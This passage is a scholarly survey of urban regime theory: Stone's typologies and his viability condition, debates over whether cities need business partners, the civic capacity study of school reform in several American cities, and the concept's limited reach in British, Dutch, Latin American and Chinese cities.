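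Gerry Stoker and Karen Mossberger's 1994 typology, designed partly for comparisons with Europe, focuses on what holds a regime's partners together. Members of an instrumental regime, such as Atlanta's, want tangible results and get selective rewards for helping. Organic regimes, found in some small towns and exclusive suburbs, rest on tradition and a close-knit population that wants to keep things as they are. A symbolic regime tries to change a city's image or ideology, and its members may agree on little except the new direction.

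These schemes emphasize two points more than Stone's does. Elkin shows how much a regime can depend on federal policy, and the organic type suggests that a wealthy suburb may work hard to stay unchanged, although Stone counts maintenance as the least demanding task. But only Stone's scheme links each type to a level of resources, so it gives the clearest idea of when a coalition should be expected to fail.

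The number of typologies kept growing. Wang (2018), in *The Extent of Policy Integration and the Formation of Urban Regimes*, lists well over a dozen works that offered one, and complains that their categories can hardly be compared along common dimensions. Dowding warned about this growth in types, and a label can easily become an empty explanation. If a researcher calls a city a development regime because it keeps building offices, and then says that it builds offices because it is a development regime, this doesn't explain why its mayors chose the partners they did.

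Stone's types partly avoid this emptiness because their order leads to predictions that can be checked. If the types are right, a progressive coalition that loses its active supporters should drift towards plain development, and one that also loses its investors should end up with routine services. But the types don't explain why a city acquires the partners it has. Explaining that was the strength of Stone's history of Atlanta.

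Wang tries to supply such an explanation by arguing that Atlanta's leaders formed a cohesive coalition because they had chosen large projects that depended on one another. A convention center, for example, is a poor investment without hotels and roads, so its backers rely on other people to build them. In Wang's account, the leaders couldn't spread their political and financial risks, and the resulting insecurity gave them a strong reason to consult one another and stay together. Stone's condition makes an ambitious agenda depend on the coalition's resources, whereas Wang suggests that such an agenda can itself hold the coalition together. Both may be true, but Wang derived the idea from Stone's material on Atlanta, so Atlanta can't be an independent test of it.

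### Whether the viability condition is circular

A researcher may judge whether a coalition's resources were sufficient only by whether it succeeded. The viability condition could then never turn out to be false, and it would add nothing to a list of successes and failures.

Stone discusses a different kind of circularity, an observable process in which a political cause's support and its feasibility increase each other. This process makes the logical problem harder to avoid, because a coalition's resources at the end of a campaign depend partly on how the campaign went. Anyone who measures support afterward will nearly always find that the winners had plenty of it.

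The remedy is to specify what a project needs, and who controls it, before the outcome is known. Lambelet (2019), in *Filling in the Resource Gap of Urban Regime Analysis*, argues that regime scholars have rarely done this. They usually give an open-ended list of resources and say that the important ones depend on the agenda. Lambelet finds that Stone's 1993 article names the necessary resources only for development regimes. This is a little unfair, since Stone does say what the more difficult types need in addition. However, one of those requirements, "organizational capacity", is much harder to identify than a building permit.

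Lambelet names and defines five resources in advance: land, law, money, expertise and democratic support. Law includes a resident's ability to challenge a plan in court, and democratic support means winning an election, a vote in parliament or a popular ballot. An exchange takes place when one actor gives another access to a resource in return for access to something else. He then uses documents and 24 interviews to trace such exchanges in major building projects in Zurich and Bern.

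Listing the resources an agenda requires makes the theory testable. A researcher could record that a coalition has land, money and expertise but no majority, predict that it will lose a required referendum, and wait for the result. That prediction would have been correct for Atlanta's 1968 rail plan, which voters rejected. The list is less useful for deciding how much of each resource is enough, and its categories suit building projects better than a campaign to change what teenagers expect from life.

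The claim that partners leave a coalition that can't deliver is easier to test, because a researcher can observe failure and departure separately. A coalition that failed at its main agenda for ten years and kept all its partners would count against Stone's claim. He could reply that the partners were getting something else, such as publicity or small contracts, but he would then have to show that this was what they had wanted.

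### Whether cities could do without business partners

David Imbroscio, a political scientist at the University of Louisville, thought that regime theorists took the need for business too much for granted. In a 1998 exchange with Stone in the *Journal of Urban Affairs*, he objected to the assumption that officials contribute political resources and businesses contribute economic ones. Lambelet agrees, pointing out that cities own airports, stadiums and transit systems, and can use them to play a more active economic role.

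Imbroscio proposed that cities could rely less on large corporations by helping small local firms, supporting community-owned enterprises, or running profitable businesses themselves. Each strategy would give a city different economic partners and so make a different regime possible. If a city got more of its jobs and revenue this way, a mayor would have less to fear from an executive who threatened to move a company elsewhere.

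Imbroscio (1998), in *The necessity of urban regime change*, traces much of his disagreement with Stone to what each thought it would take to correct the injustices in cities. Imbroscio considered a fundamental change in urban regimes essential, and thought that Stone apparently did not. This may understate Stone's dissatisfaction, since his 1993 article argued that a city can pursue a wider agenda only if people from outside business join its governing coalition. But Stone expected them to govern alongside business and looked to political leadership to bring the two together, while Imbroscio wanted to change the economy that makes business so hard for cities to refuse.

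The argument continued for several years. Imbroscio (2003), in *Overcoming the neglect of economics in urban regime theory*, accepted that regime theory deserved its leading position but said that it limited its findings and advice by failing to examine economic questions systematically. After Stone responded, Imbroscio (2004) focused his reply, *The imperative of economics in urban political analysis*, on what Stone had called the "economic imperative".

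Imbroscio is right that the theory should not treat a city's dependence on big investors as fixed. Stone mentions in his own article that labor unions helped finance New York's long-running progressive housing policy, an example of large-scale investment from outside business. He adds that such investors may be inexperienced and therefore harder to work with. This is a real drawback, but it might shrink as they gained experience.

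It is less clear that the alternatives would be easier to govern with. A city that wants to run its own businesses needs capital and managers, and one that relies on many small firms has to coordinate more partners than Mayor Lee did. By Stone's reasoning, both agendas are more demanding than ordinary development, at least at the start. Atlanta's airport shows some of what public ownership can achieve. Because the city owned it, Maynard Jackson could insist on a share of the work for minority-owned firms. He still needed airlines to use the terminal and contractors to build it, but they had to negotiate with him.

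## Civic capacity and the eleven-city study of school reform

Stone ranked expanding opportunities for poorer residents as the hardest agenda a city could attempt, but he had few real examples of it. School reform came close to such an agenda, and in the early 1990s he and other political scientists began comparing it across large American cities. Hardly anyone in those cities opposed better schools, so open opposition could not explain why the schools so seldom improved.

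The researchers looked for civic capacity, the ability of different sectors of a community to act together on a shared public problem. Stone, Henig, Jones and colleagues (2001) argue in *Building Civic Capacity* that most urban school reforms failed because cities lacked it. A grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, divides civic capacity into civic mobilization, the degree to which different sectors come together in sustained support of reform, and shared understanding, the extent to which they agree on what is wrong.

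Civic capacity is the ability to work together on a problem that the whole community shares, whereas the partners in a regime can work together on whatever suits them. A city can have civic capacity for one problem and lack it for another.

Social capital, the trust and personal ties that make cooperation easier, can help create civic capacity but isn't the same thing. Members of a church may trust one another completely and still have no dealings with the employers or school officials whose help they need. Administrative competence is different from both. A good superintendent can balance a budget and repair roofs without much outside help, but may not be able to stop the next superintendent from ending a reading program.

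### Why schools are a hard test

School reform depends on many more people than redevelopment does. In 1989 Paul Hill and two colleagues described these people as a double helix, with businesses, foundations, nonprofits and elected officials in the outer strand and administrators, teachers and parents in the inner strand. Those in the outer strand can raise money and change who sits on the school board, but only those in the inner strand can change what happens in lessons.

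Coalition partners can't divide better reading scores as they can building contracts, but school systems employ so many people that they have many small opportunities to hand out. Los Angeles had more than 26,000 teachers in 1995. But these rewards mostly go to people for keeping things as they are. School administrators already have salaries that reform might threaten, whereas contractors get paid only if the coalition builds something. Marschall and Shah (2005), in *Keeping Policy Churn Off the Agenda*, cite the political scientist Marion Orr's term for the result, an "employment regime", in which administrators, activists and union leaders control school policy in ways that protect their own positions.

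### Many reforms and little lasting change

The National Science Foundation paid for the study. The original grant abstract listed ten cities, but the researchers later dropped Miami and Philadelphia and added Boston, Pittsburgh and St. Louis. The other eight were Atlanta, Baltimore, Denver, Detroit, Houston, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington. The sample was therefore not random, and Boston and Pittsburgh, both late additions, provided some of the best examples of successful mobilization.

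In 1993 and 1994, a team in each city gathered documents and conducted interviews using a common guide. The teams interviewed people with influence over many local issues, representatives of community groups, and specialists who knew how the schools carried out their programs. They completed 516 interviews in all, ranging from 26 in Houston to 63 in Detroit.

The researchers drew up a long checklist of reforms, expecting some cities to be trying many of them and others few or none. Henig (1999) reports in *Building Conditions for Sustainable School Reform in the District of Columbia* that almost every city had some examples of almost every type. Washington's school system, which many people considered a dismal failure, had an Afrocentric curriculum in one school, a bilingual program in another and a travel and tourism course in a third. About 50 schools were piloting school improvement programs.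 Hardly anyone evaluated these efforts, and the central office often couldn't list them all.

This finding counts against two common explanations of why schools don't improve: that educators don't know what works, and that a self-interested bureaucracy blocks anything new. Henig thinks school officials behaved more like gullible consumers than complacent bureaucrats, since they kept adopting new ideas but couldn't spread them across a city or sustain them. The education researcher Frederick Hess calls this "policy churn", in which each new group of leaders adopts its own reforms before the last ones have had time to work. An official may find it easier to add a program than to defend an existing one, because a new program hasn't yet had disappointing results.

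*Building Civic Capacity* compares the cities' levels of mobilization and relates them to the effort each put into education policy. Researchers in Philadelphia later summarized the results as showing that cities with more civic capacity were more successful at designing, carrying out and sustaining reform. Whether civic capacity caused this success is less certain, because the teams studied mobilization and reform over the same period, and a promising reform can itself attract supporters. *Civic capacity in educational reform efforts* (2011) compares a new school regime with an established one in two Rust Belt cities and concludes that a regime's purpose, civic capacity and engagement depend on one another.

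### Boston and St. Louis

Boston and St. Louis had similar proportions of poor pupils in 1995, when 73 per cent of pupils in Boston and 76 per cent in St. Louis received free lunches. In a 1999 book written with a colleague, John Portz and Lana Stein, political scientists who worked on the project, judged Pittsburgh the most successful of three cities at building civic capacity, Boston second and St. Louis clearly the weakest. In Voices in Urban Education's *Communities and Schools* (2009), Portz, Stein and Sabina Deitrick followed the same cities up to 2007.

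In 1992, Boston first replaced its elected school committee of thirteen, which had often fought with the mayor over money, with a committee of seven appointed by the mayor. Thomas Menino, mayor throughout the period, thought that failing schools would undermine his plans for the city and regularly supported the school budget. Thomas Payzant, who became superintendent in 1995, had a five-year plan for improving teaching and stayed for eleven years. The president of the teachers' union held his post for twenty years. These leaders knew one another well, much as Atlanta's negotiators did, and this helped them get through their quarrels.

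Boston also had an organization that connected the outer strand with the inner one, the Boston Plan for Excellence, through which business leaders worked with the schools. It had a staff of more than twenty-five, helped design reforms and coached teachers. It also played a key part in raising over $65 million for the schools between 1995 and 2004. Parents and neighborhood groups had less influence. One group of critics complained in 1997 that Payzant was moving too slowly, and another said in 2006 that the system "urgently needed transformative change".

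In St. Louis, a desegregation agreement and the busing it required dominated school politics for almost two decades after 1982. About half the city's children attended private or church schools, and few white officials had gone to the public schools or sent their children there. Politicians valued the schools mainly as a source of patronage jobs. Black politicians allied with the middle-class Black professionals whom the schools employed. Civic Progress, an organization of the city's largest corporations, supported some school board candidates but preferred to do little else.

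In 2003 Mayor Francis Slay brought business leaders and community organizations together behind four candidates for the seven-member school board. Civic Progress provided most of the money, the teachers' union endorsed three of the candidates, and all four won easily. The new majority then hired a corporate turnaround firm for $5 million with little consultation. An executive from the firm, who had revived the clothing company Brooks Brothers, became acting superintendent. Board members soon learned that the deficit was $73 million, not the $20 million they had expected.

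The board needed cooperation to deal with a deficit this large, but the backers of the 2003 slate had agreed only on whom to elect. They were an electoral coalition and never became a governing coalition. The union feared layoffs. The board closed twelve schools, mostly in Black neighborhoods on the north side, and angry crowds filled its meetings. Opponents of the reforms won the 2005 and 2006 elections and dismissed the next superintendent. The state took over the schools in 2007, with the mayor's support.

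The two cities also differed in ways that had little to do with coalitions. Boston had more universities and foundations to draw on, and St. Louis spent years under court supervision. Pittsburgh is a useful third case because its civic capacity changed while the city stayed much the same. From the early 1980s, one superintendent built close ties with business leaders and the University of Pittsburgh. Between 1992 and 1999 the city had three superintendents, and business leaders turned their attention to the declining regional economy. Proposals to close schools then divided residents by race and class.

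In 2002 three foundations announced that they would stop funding the Pittsburgh schools, withdrawing $3.5 million and complaining publicly of "bickering, distrust and chaotic decision-making". Stone would expect this of partners in a coalition that can't deliver. But the foundations still helped to start A+ Schools, a nonprofit that reports on each school's results and sends volunteers to evaluate the board. By 2006 a new superintendent could close twenty-two schools with the support of a majority of the board. His predecessor had tried to close fewer and failed. Civic capacity can therefore disappear within a few years and also return, so a single study of a city is weak evidence of how long it lasts.

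### Four cities with Black leadership

Jeffrey Henig and three colleagues, including Orr, examined Atlanta, Baltimore, Detroit and Washington in *The Color of School Reform* (1999). In all four cities, most pupils were Black, and control of city government and the school system had passed from white to Black leaders. The change did not bring broad improvement, although voters might have expected it from leaders who shared their experience of neglected schools.

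This result extends Stone's findings in Atlanta to a goal that mattered more to most families than downtown offices did. Winning office gave Black leaders control over appointments and budgets, and it opened good jobs to people whom school systems had long excluded. These gains also gave many middle-class Black families a stake in the school system as an employer, so a mayor who wanted to close schools or change how principals got their posts might have to confront some of the people who had helped elect him. White business leaders also had reason to stay away, because a Black community might well see their criticism of the schools as an attempt to take back control.

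Washington never developed a broad coalition for better schools, despite some apparent advantages. Henig points out that it was the first large American city with a Black majority. It may have had the country's largest and best-educated Black middle class, and many of its leaders had learned to organize in the civil rights movement. Henig suggests that no such coalition formed partly because Congress and the courts had made so many of the important decisions, which left residents with less reason to build one. Active parents put much of their effort into individual schools, and only a small proportion of schools benefited.

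In November 1996, a financial control board created by Congress gave the city's schools "an absolute F". It fired the superintendent, replaced him with a retired general, Julius Becton, and moved most of the elected school board's powers to new trustees. Some leaders protested the loss of self-government, but Henig was struck by how few residents did. Many seemed too tired of bad schools to object. Becton had plenty of legal authority, but Henig warned that the reforms would not last without local people willing to defend them after Congress lost interest.

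Economic decline may also explain the difference from Boston, since a city that loses factories and taxpayers has less money for schools whoever governs it. The proportion of poor pupils doesn't by itself explain the difference, because it was slightly lower than Boston's in all four cities (72 per cent in Atlanta and Detroit, 67 per cent in Washington and 62 per cent in Baltimore). But these figures are based on free lunches, which measure the poverty of pupils and not the wealth of a city's taxpayers or employers, so money may still account for part of the difference. A study of four cities with Black leadership also can't separate the effects of race from those of other troubles the cities shared.

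### Testing the interviews against newspapers

Marschall and Shah used the project's interviews to study how far influential people in each city agreed. They focused on the four groups that respondents most often named as important in education: school administrators, business, local government and community groups. They measured how many members of each group named their own group as a key player, how many named the same main problem, how many named the same best solution, and how many named the mayor as a key player. They averaged the first three measures across the groups and ranked the cities by all four.

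They then read each city's leading newspaper for 1993 and 1994. They recorded which problems and solutions it reported most often, and which groups it named as supporters or opponents of the most popular solution. This gave them a source that didn't depend on what respondents said about themselves. The table lists the cities by Marschall and Shah's ranking, which is separate from the one in *Building Civic Capacity*.

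| City | Name their own group (%) | Agree on the problem (%) | Agree on the solution (%) | Name the mayor (%) | Mentions for / against the leading reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 81 | 83 | 66 | 68 | 3 / 6 |
| Detroit | 83 | 80 | 61 | 45 | 46 / 4 |
| Boston | 77 | 83 | 40 | 78 | 58 / 10 |
| Pittsburgh | 62 | 73 | 68 | 53 | 66 / 4 |
| Atlanta | 70 | 74 | 63 | 32 | 14 / 0 |
| San Francisco | 76 | 50 | 69 | 36 | 32 / 17 |
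| Denver | 80 | 75 | 49 | 45 | 5 / 5 |
| Washington | 64 | 73 | 56 | 65 | 44 / 25 |
| Los Angeles | 80 | 57 | 59 | 32 | 6 / 9 |
| St. Louis | 58 | 64 | 61 | 47 | 29 / 0 |
| Houston | 52 | 40 | 62 | 23 | 23 / 6 |

People agreed more about what was wrong than about what to do. In seven cities, agreement on the main problem was above 70 per cent, but agreement on the solution never reached that level. The top problem in the newspapers matched the top problem in the interviews in six cities, but the top solution matched in only four. Both matched in Boston, San Francisco and Washington. Marschall and Shah think disagreement over solutions helps explain policy churn, because a city that can't settle on one solution tries each in turn.

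They also suggest that a strong mayor can help bring people together. In cities where more people named the mayor, people also agreed more about the problem (*r* = 0.74). This was the only significant correlation among the four measures, and it is partly due to Houston, whose figures are based on only twelve people. Without Houston, it falls to about 0.64. The newspaper evidence is weaker, because the correlation between naming the mayor and the number of supportive mentions is only about 0.4, which could easily arise by chance among eleven cities. Marschall and Shah also print different mayoral figures for five cities in two of their tables, though this correlation is about the same with either set.

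Baltimore and Boston make it doubtful that this kind of agreement amounts to civic capacity. Baltimore ranked first, yet its newspaper mentioned opponents of the leading reform twice as often as supporters. Boston had the least agreement on a solution but later sustained a single reform program for a decade. The interviews took place before Payzant arrived, so people may have come to agree on his plan because it had money and the mayor's support. This would fit Stone's view that people adjust what they want to what looks achievable. If so, a city needs partners who will commit to trying something, and they can agree on the details later.

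### Reform with few partners in Chicago and Philadelphia

*Building Civic Capacity* says that all or most of a community's important actors have to join in. Chicago casts some doubt on this, because Dorothy Shipps, an education scholar, found that some of the city's school reforms rested on narrow coalitions. In 1988 the Illinois legislature gave elected councils at individual schools substantial authority over budgets and staff. In 1995 it put the system under Mayor Richard M. Daley. The second reform needed fewer partners, since a legislature and a willing mayor can change who is in charge, while school councils need parents in every neighborhood to serve on them.

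A narrow coalition may therefore be enough to change how a city governs its schools, but is less likely to change teaching. Anthony Bryk and his colleagues found that decentralization had led some Chicago schools to collect unrelated programs like ornaments on a Christmas tree. These schools kept raising money for new initiatives to replace the ones they already had.

Philadelphia tried to reform its schools with few partners after Pennsylvania took them over in 2001. A School Reform Commission, with three members chosen by the governor and two by the mayor, replaced the mayor-appointed board. The commission hired outside organizations to run schools and provide services, and it expanded charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently managed. In *A Philadelphia Story*, Gold, Simon and colleagues (2007) asked whether civic capacity could develop in such a system. According to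 Research for Action, the nonprofit that published the study, the researchers interviewed more than 65 local leaders and district administrators and followed several organizations active in education.

They found plenty of activity but little that brought groups together. The commission settled its differences in private, at least in its first years, and strictly limited who could speak at its meetings. The district spent a quarter of its operating budget on outside contracts. Many community organizations took part mainly as contractors, which made it harder for them to question the district's policies. Like Atlanta's small opportunities, the contracts gave each group little reason to combine with the others.

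The groups that did well had goals the district already shared. One wanted more school choice for middle-class families, to make the downtown more attractive, and its leader knew the city's elite. Another wanted charter schools and tuition help for Black families, and had allies in state politics. A youth group that wanted good small high schools in poor neighborhoods and a coalition concerned with equity both struggled. Both groups could organize people, but the district dealt more easily with individual complaints than with collective demands.

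The public accepted the new arrangement as long as the schools seemed to be improving. In May 2007 the district reported a deficit of $182 million and proposed cuts. Parents, community organizations and local leaders protested the cuts and six years of private decisions. People who might have helped the commission demand more money from the state began to question how it spent the money it already had. Gold and colleagues take this as a sign that the reforms had never created civic capacity.

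Part of this conclusion follows from Gold and colleagues' definition, which requires elite and low-income groups to collaborate as equals. No commission that decides in private could meet that requirement. Boston would also fail, since they note that its grassroots groups had less say in decisions. Stone himself expects coalition partners to contribute unequally. The collapse of public support in 2007 is better evidence, because it shows that the commission lacked allies when it needed them. But a large deficit would have caused protests in almost any city, so the collapse doesn't prove that a more open process would have prevented them.

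### Whether pupils learned more

Civic capacity could sustain a poor reform for years without helping pupils. Portz, Stein and Deitrick argue that it doesn't raise test scores by itself, though they consider it essential to making improvement possible. A district still needs a suitable curriculum, good teaching and training for its teachers.

Results in their three cities fit this view. Boston's scores rose over the decade to 2007. They remained below state and national averages but compared reasonably well with those of other cities, and Boston won the Broad Prize for urban education in 2006. Nearly half of its tenth-grade pupils were still not proficient in mathematics and English, and a large gap between racial groups remained. Results were mixed in Pittsburgh and declined in St. Louis. These three cases are weak evidence, however, because Boston's pupils may have gained as much from the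 city's prosperity or Payzant's skill as from the coalition behind him.

In Philadelphia, by contrast, the district reported better results in the early grades during the same years in which Gold and colleagues found little civic capacity. These were the district's own reports, and the extra money that came with the takeover may explain some of the gains. Still, they suggest that scores can rise for a few years without a broad coalition. Civic capacity may matter more for keeping gains through a budget crisis or a change of superintendent than for producing them.

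More reform isn't necessarily better for pupils either. Henig describes Valerie Lee and Julia Smith's analysis of a national survey that followed pupils over time. Pupils in public schools that had adopted at least three of twelve unconventional practices did better than similar pupils in more traditional schools, but the advantage was smaller in schools that tried to change too much at once. This is a reason to judge a coalition's achievements by what pupils learn rather than by how much reform it undertakes, because a district making many changes may be doing worse than one that adopts a few and keeps them.

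Some of the more encouraging evidence comes from organizing by parents and young people. Researchers at the Annenberg Institute for School Reform studied such organizing in seven cities and reported in 2008 that it contributed to school improvements and, in several places, to higher student achievement. The institute isn't a neutral judge, because it also gives these groups research and technical help. In New York, a coalition of parents, with the institute's help, got the city to commit $444 million to science laboratories for schools with middle grades. The campaign shows that people without much money can win resources for a specific purpose, but it doesn't show how much their children learned as a result.

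A more recent study of Detroit, *Reforma de la educación urbana en tiempos wicked*, compares how the leaders of different school regimes tried to build civic capacity. Some tried much harder than others, but more effort did not necessarily bring the policies they wanted. The study attributes this partly to decades of market-based reform that had taken away much of the city's control over its schools. Leaders could involve more people and still lack the authority to make the decisions they needed.

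## What counts as an urban regime, and where the concept fails to travel

Clarence Stone developed his account of urban regimes by studying Atlanta. Other scholars soon applied it to school systems, suburbs, and cities in Europe, Canada and Australia. Some of these had little in common with Atlanta except that several organizations cooperated. In 1993, for example, two researchers described a regime in Bristol, England, although business took no part in it and the partners had no strong consensus. Scholars have proposed at least thirty variations since the turn of the century, according to *Using the Urban Regime Framework to Study Processes of Urban Governance* (van Ostaaijen, 2024).

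A list like this might mean that many cities govern themselves much as Atlanta did, or only that scholars now use the word "regime" more loosely. The difference matters because Stone's explanation depends on particular facts about Atlanta. His findings about why executives stayed in a coalition are of little use for understanding a city where executives never joined one.

### Covering more cases by saying less

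Giovanni Sartori had already described the general problem in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970), which distinguished a term's extension, the things it applies to, from its intension, the properties a thing must have for the term to apply. A scholar who wants a term to cover more cases should drop some of those properties.

In an example Sartori borrowed from the sociologist Neil Smelser, "civil service" only makes sense in a society with a formal state. "Administration" covers more societies, and "staff" covers almost any political arrangement because it requires so little. Moving from "civil service" to "staff" means saying less about each society, but what remains can still be precise. Sartori called this climbing a ladder of abstraction and had no objection to it. As Mair (2008) put it, we have to lighten our concepts so that they can travel farther.

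Concept stretching means applying a term to cases that lack some of its defining properties while keeping its old associations, so that its definition becomes vague. *Comparing and Miscomparing* (Sartori 1991) calls the results "cat-dogs", meaning groupings that don't correspond to any real kind of thing. Someone who studied cat-dogs would find that about half of them bark, and might spend years looking for the cause without realizing that the category mixes two kinds of animal.

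A concept can also be too general. Sartori thought that a useful concept has to exclude something, and he complained that political scientists who explained everything by "groups" had never said what was not a group. The concept of an urban regime fails the same test if nobody can name a city without one, because "regime" then means only the way a city is run.

### Mossberger and Stoker's four criteria

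Karen Mossberger and Gerry Stoker, whose 1994 typology had helped take the concept abroad, warned in *The evolution of urban regime theory* (2001) that some applications had stretched it so far that it risked becoming meaningless. They objected to researchers who assumed that every city had a regime instead of finding out whether it did. To restore the concept's limits, they set out four criteria, each of which helps to exclude a different kind of mistake.

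A regime's partners must come from both inside and outside government and must include business, though others can belong too. This excludes a program that a city council and a police force run together, because however well they cooperate, they haven't joined public authority to private resources.

The partners must also produce something together by pooling resources that no single partner has. An alliance that only wins elections is not a regime, and neither is a council that gets results by issuing orders.

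Urban regimes need an identifiable agenda that a researcher can relate to the coalition's membership. This excludes a committee that meets for years without agreeing on any goals. It also excludes a city whose officials pursue whatever a national ministry will pay for, because the agenda would probably stay the same if the local partners changed.

Finally, the cooperation must be longstanding, which rules out an alliance for a single project or a single mayor's program. Mossberger and Stoker criticized a 1997 study for treating temporary shifts in strategy under three consecutive New York mayors as changes of regime.

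The criteria don't say how long a pattern has to last, and scholars disagree widely. According to van Ostaaijen, one pair of authors thought a regime takes several decades to develop. Another pair wrote mainly about partnerships that had run for 20 to 50 years but didn't call them regimes. Yet plenty of articles apply the word to a government that served for four or six years.

By 2005 Stone himself defined regimes more loosely, keeping only the four components from his Atlanta study: members, an agenda, resources and a way of cooperating. He wrote that no particular group, including business, had to belong, because membership depends on whom a coalition needs to address its chosen problem. He also cared more about whether a coalition could set priorities and act on them than about how long it lasted.

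By Sartori's rules, this moves the concept up the ladder of abstraction rather than stretching it, because Stone said openly what he had dropped. Mossberger and Stoker worry that he moved it too far. They argued that without business in the definition, nobody could distinguish a regime from a policy network or from urban governance, a broad term for the ways public and private bodies manage a city's affairs together.

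### Business in British cities

Researchers have applied American urban theories to Britain more often than to most countries, so it is a good place to test them. *Domesticating Urban Theory?* (Wood 2004) reviews this work and concludes that the theories explain little in Britain, even when researchers apply them carefully.

American theories predict that firms which can't easily leave a city will organize to influence its politics. Kevin Cox and Andrew Mair called this difficulty in leaving "local dependence." Wood searched recent studies for businesses that were both locally dependent and politically active, and found no lasting coalition of them.

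Manchester came closest. A group of property owners there tried to get the city to change how it marketed itself, to protect the value of their land and buildings. They succeeded and soon disbanded. In Glasgow, a partnership called the Glasgow Operatives Club tried to attract investment, but most of its member firms didn't depend on the local economy, and the firms took part one project at a time. Bristol's business leaders were more active, although few seemed to gain directly from it. They complained that the city was complacent and spoke of a duty to give something back to it.

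Wood and two colleagues interviewed 34 business people and 20 representatives of government, partnerships and business organizations in three struggling industrial towns in the north and midlands of England. Some of the business people had a clear financial interest in local politics, but many described an attachment to the place instead. Several firms did not want growth. A manager at a large manufacturer thought a recession would probably help by making workers easier to find, and other employers feared that new firms would push up wages and poach their staff.

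People seldom tell a researcher that they joined a committee to raise the value of their land, so talk of duty is weak evidence of their motives. But Wood's team also asked about each firm's assets, suppliers, customers and workers, and found no simple relationship between these ties and political activity. Molotch expected local business to unite around growth, so the firms that preferred high unemployment are a bigger problem for his theory than for Stone's. Stone thought people had to build agreement on an agenda, though nobody had done so in these towns.

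British business people were nevertheless more prominent in city politics than at any time since the Victorian era. The geographers Jamie Peck and Adam Tickell argued that the national government had drafted them onto new public bodies to help restructure local government. Wood finds this account incomplete, because nobody was forced to serve and business members soon demanded more money and discretion than ministers had planned to give them. But to the extent that Peck and Tickell are right, such partnerships also have trouble meeting the agenda criterion, because much of what they do originates with the national government.

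Some researchers have nevertheless found regimes in Britain. Misener and Mason (2008) examined coalitions that used sporting events to promote growth in Manchester, Edmonton in Canada and Melbourne in Australia. They applied Keith Dowding's set of conditions and found a regime in each city. These regimes most resembled the symbolic type that Stoker and Mossberger (1994) described in *Urban Regime Theory in Comparative Perspective*. This doesn't contradict the finding about Manchester's property owners, who were a different coalition with a different aim. So a researcher who asks whether Manchester has a regime must first specify whose cooperation they mean and what it is for.

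Dowding and several colleagues published a study of regime politics in London's local government in 1999. Wood lists it among British works that pay more attention to local authorities than to business. A London borough whose council kept to a distinctive program for many years could meet the criteria for agenda and duration, but it would not meet the criterion for partners unless a researcher could also show what business contributed. Without that evidence, the simplest explanation for the program's persistence might be that one party kept winning elections.

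### Public money, public land and political parties

European cities generally need business less than American ones. Van Ostaaijen quotes Mossberger's explanation that European cities get more money from central government, have more comprehensive planning controls, and own more land. A city funded mainly by national grants loses less revenue when an employer leaves. A city that owns a building site doesn't have to persuade anyone to sell it, and can set terms for whoever builds there, as Atlanta did at its airport.

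A mayor also has less need to assemble support through personal deals where strong parties negotiate a common program and supply the votes to pass it. National parties and ministries connect a city's politicians to people above them. One scholar of Bristol thought these vertical links mattered much more in British local politics than the horizontal links between local partners that regime theory emphasizes.

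Rotterdam, a Dutch city of about 600,000 people, shows how much a coalition can do with these means. In 2001 a new mayor, appointed by the national government, wanted a more coordinated effort against crime and disorder, but the council, which the Labor Party dominated, did not support him. The next year a new party, Livable Rotterdam, won 34.7 per cent of the vote after a bitter campaign. Its leader, Pim Fortuyn, had called Islam a backward culture and demanded much stricter limits on immigration. Three established parties with 30 of the 45 council seats had said they would not negotiate with Livable Rotterdam, but after the election two of them formed a majority with it.

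The new majority controlled the budget and moved 100 million euros to public safety between 2002 and 2006. The police got more authority, the city used more cameras and stop-and-search, and inspectors checked bars and restaurants more often. The police and the district attorney set targets at the mayor's request and worked closely with the coalition.

This success is awkward for regime theory because the voters changed, then the governing partners, and then what the city did, as Dahl's followers would have expected. Nothing so simple happened in Atlanta after Maynard Jackson's election in 1973. Rotterdam probably differed because government already controlled most of what its agenda required. The case therefore supports Stone's rule that resources must match the agenda, but counts against his view that holding office enables people to do relatively little. However, policing needs little private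 capital in any country, so Rotterdam doesn't show that a Dutch council could rebuild a business district by itself.

A housing program in the region around Arnhem and Nijmegen had more in common with an American development regime. The regional government and its municipalities agreed to build 26,000 homes between 2005 and 2010, and construction companies were glad to join. After the financial crisis, the regional board wanted to build fewer homes, but many municipalities wanted to keep their plans. Around 2010 the national government took away some of the board's money and powers for reasons unrelated to the region, and many municipalities then felt less need to listen to it. Atlanta's mayors worried that executives would withdraw their investment, and reliance on central funding left this coalition just as vulnerable to a ministry's decisions.

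Two other Dutch regions, the Achterhoek and the Hoeksche Waard, raise a problem for the agenda criterion. Population decline was expected in both, and around 2010 local businesses and community groups helped to start partnerships to deal with it. Over time, local governments became more involved and businesses slightly less, yet the agendas focused more on the economy, the opposite of what the change in membership would suggest. The partners wanted a more positive goal than managing decline, which is understandable because a coalition in a shrinking region has to distribute losses, whereas Atlanta's had contracts to distribute.

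### Latin American and Chinese cities

Bassols Ricárdez (2021) writes in *Régimen urbano* that regime theory was never meant for Latin American cities and had little influence on research in the region. The first Mexican study to use the approach ran from 2002 to 2005 and examined four municipalities in metropolitan Monterrey with very different party politics. He coordinated the resulting book.

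Bassols Ricárdez argues that power in a large Latin American metropolis has no single center. Several levels of government overlap with business groups and civic organizations that follow different logics. The mayor of the central city has to manage several agendas and usually can't get everyone to agree on one. He thinks mayors in the United States and Canada have more room to bargain with business and to reward other groups. In Mexican cities the ruling party also dominates civic organizations, while parties had little role in Atlanta.

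The lack of Latin American regimes in the literature doesn't prove there are none. Bassols Ricárdez quotes Emilio Duhau, who complained that Latin American scholars read research from other regions while most scholars trained in the United States ignore theirs. Bassols Ricárdez also points to a 2015 study of powerful groups and urban projects in Buenos Aires as a sign of continuing interest. He suggests that Stone's types might help compare left-wing governments in cities such as Porto Alegre, Montevideo and Bogotá.

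Chinese cities are even further from the setting Stone assumed, because the state owns urban land and the Communist Party chooses the mayors. Officials and developers there may cooperate as closely as Atlanta's leaders did, but an explanation based on competitive elections and privately owned land can't account for their cooperation.

### The criteria applied

| Arrangement | Public and private partners, including business | Cooperation to produce results | Agenda related to membership | Lasting pattern |
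|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 1946–1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through several changes of mayor |
| Manchester property owners | Yes, led by business | Yes, on city marketing | Yes | No, they disbanded after succeeding |
| Glasgow Operatives Club | Yes | Some, project by project | Weak, since most firms didn't depend on the city | Doubtful |
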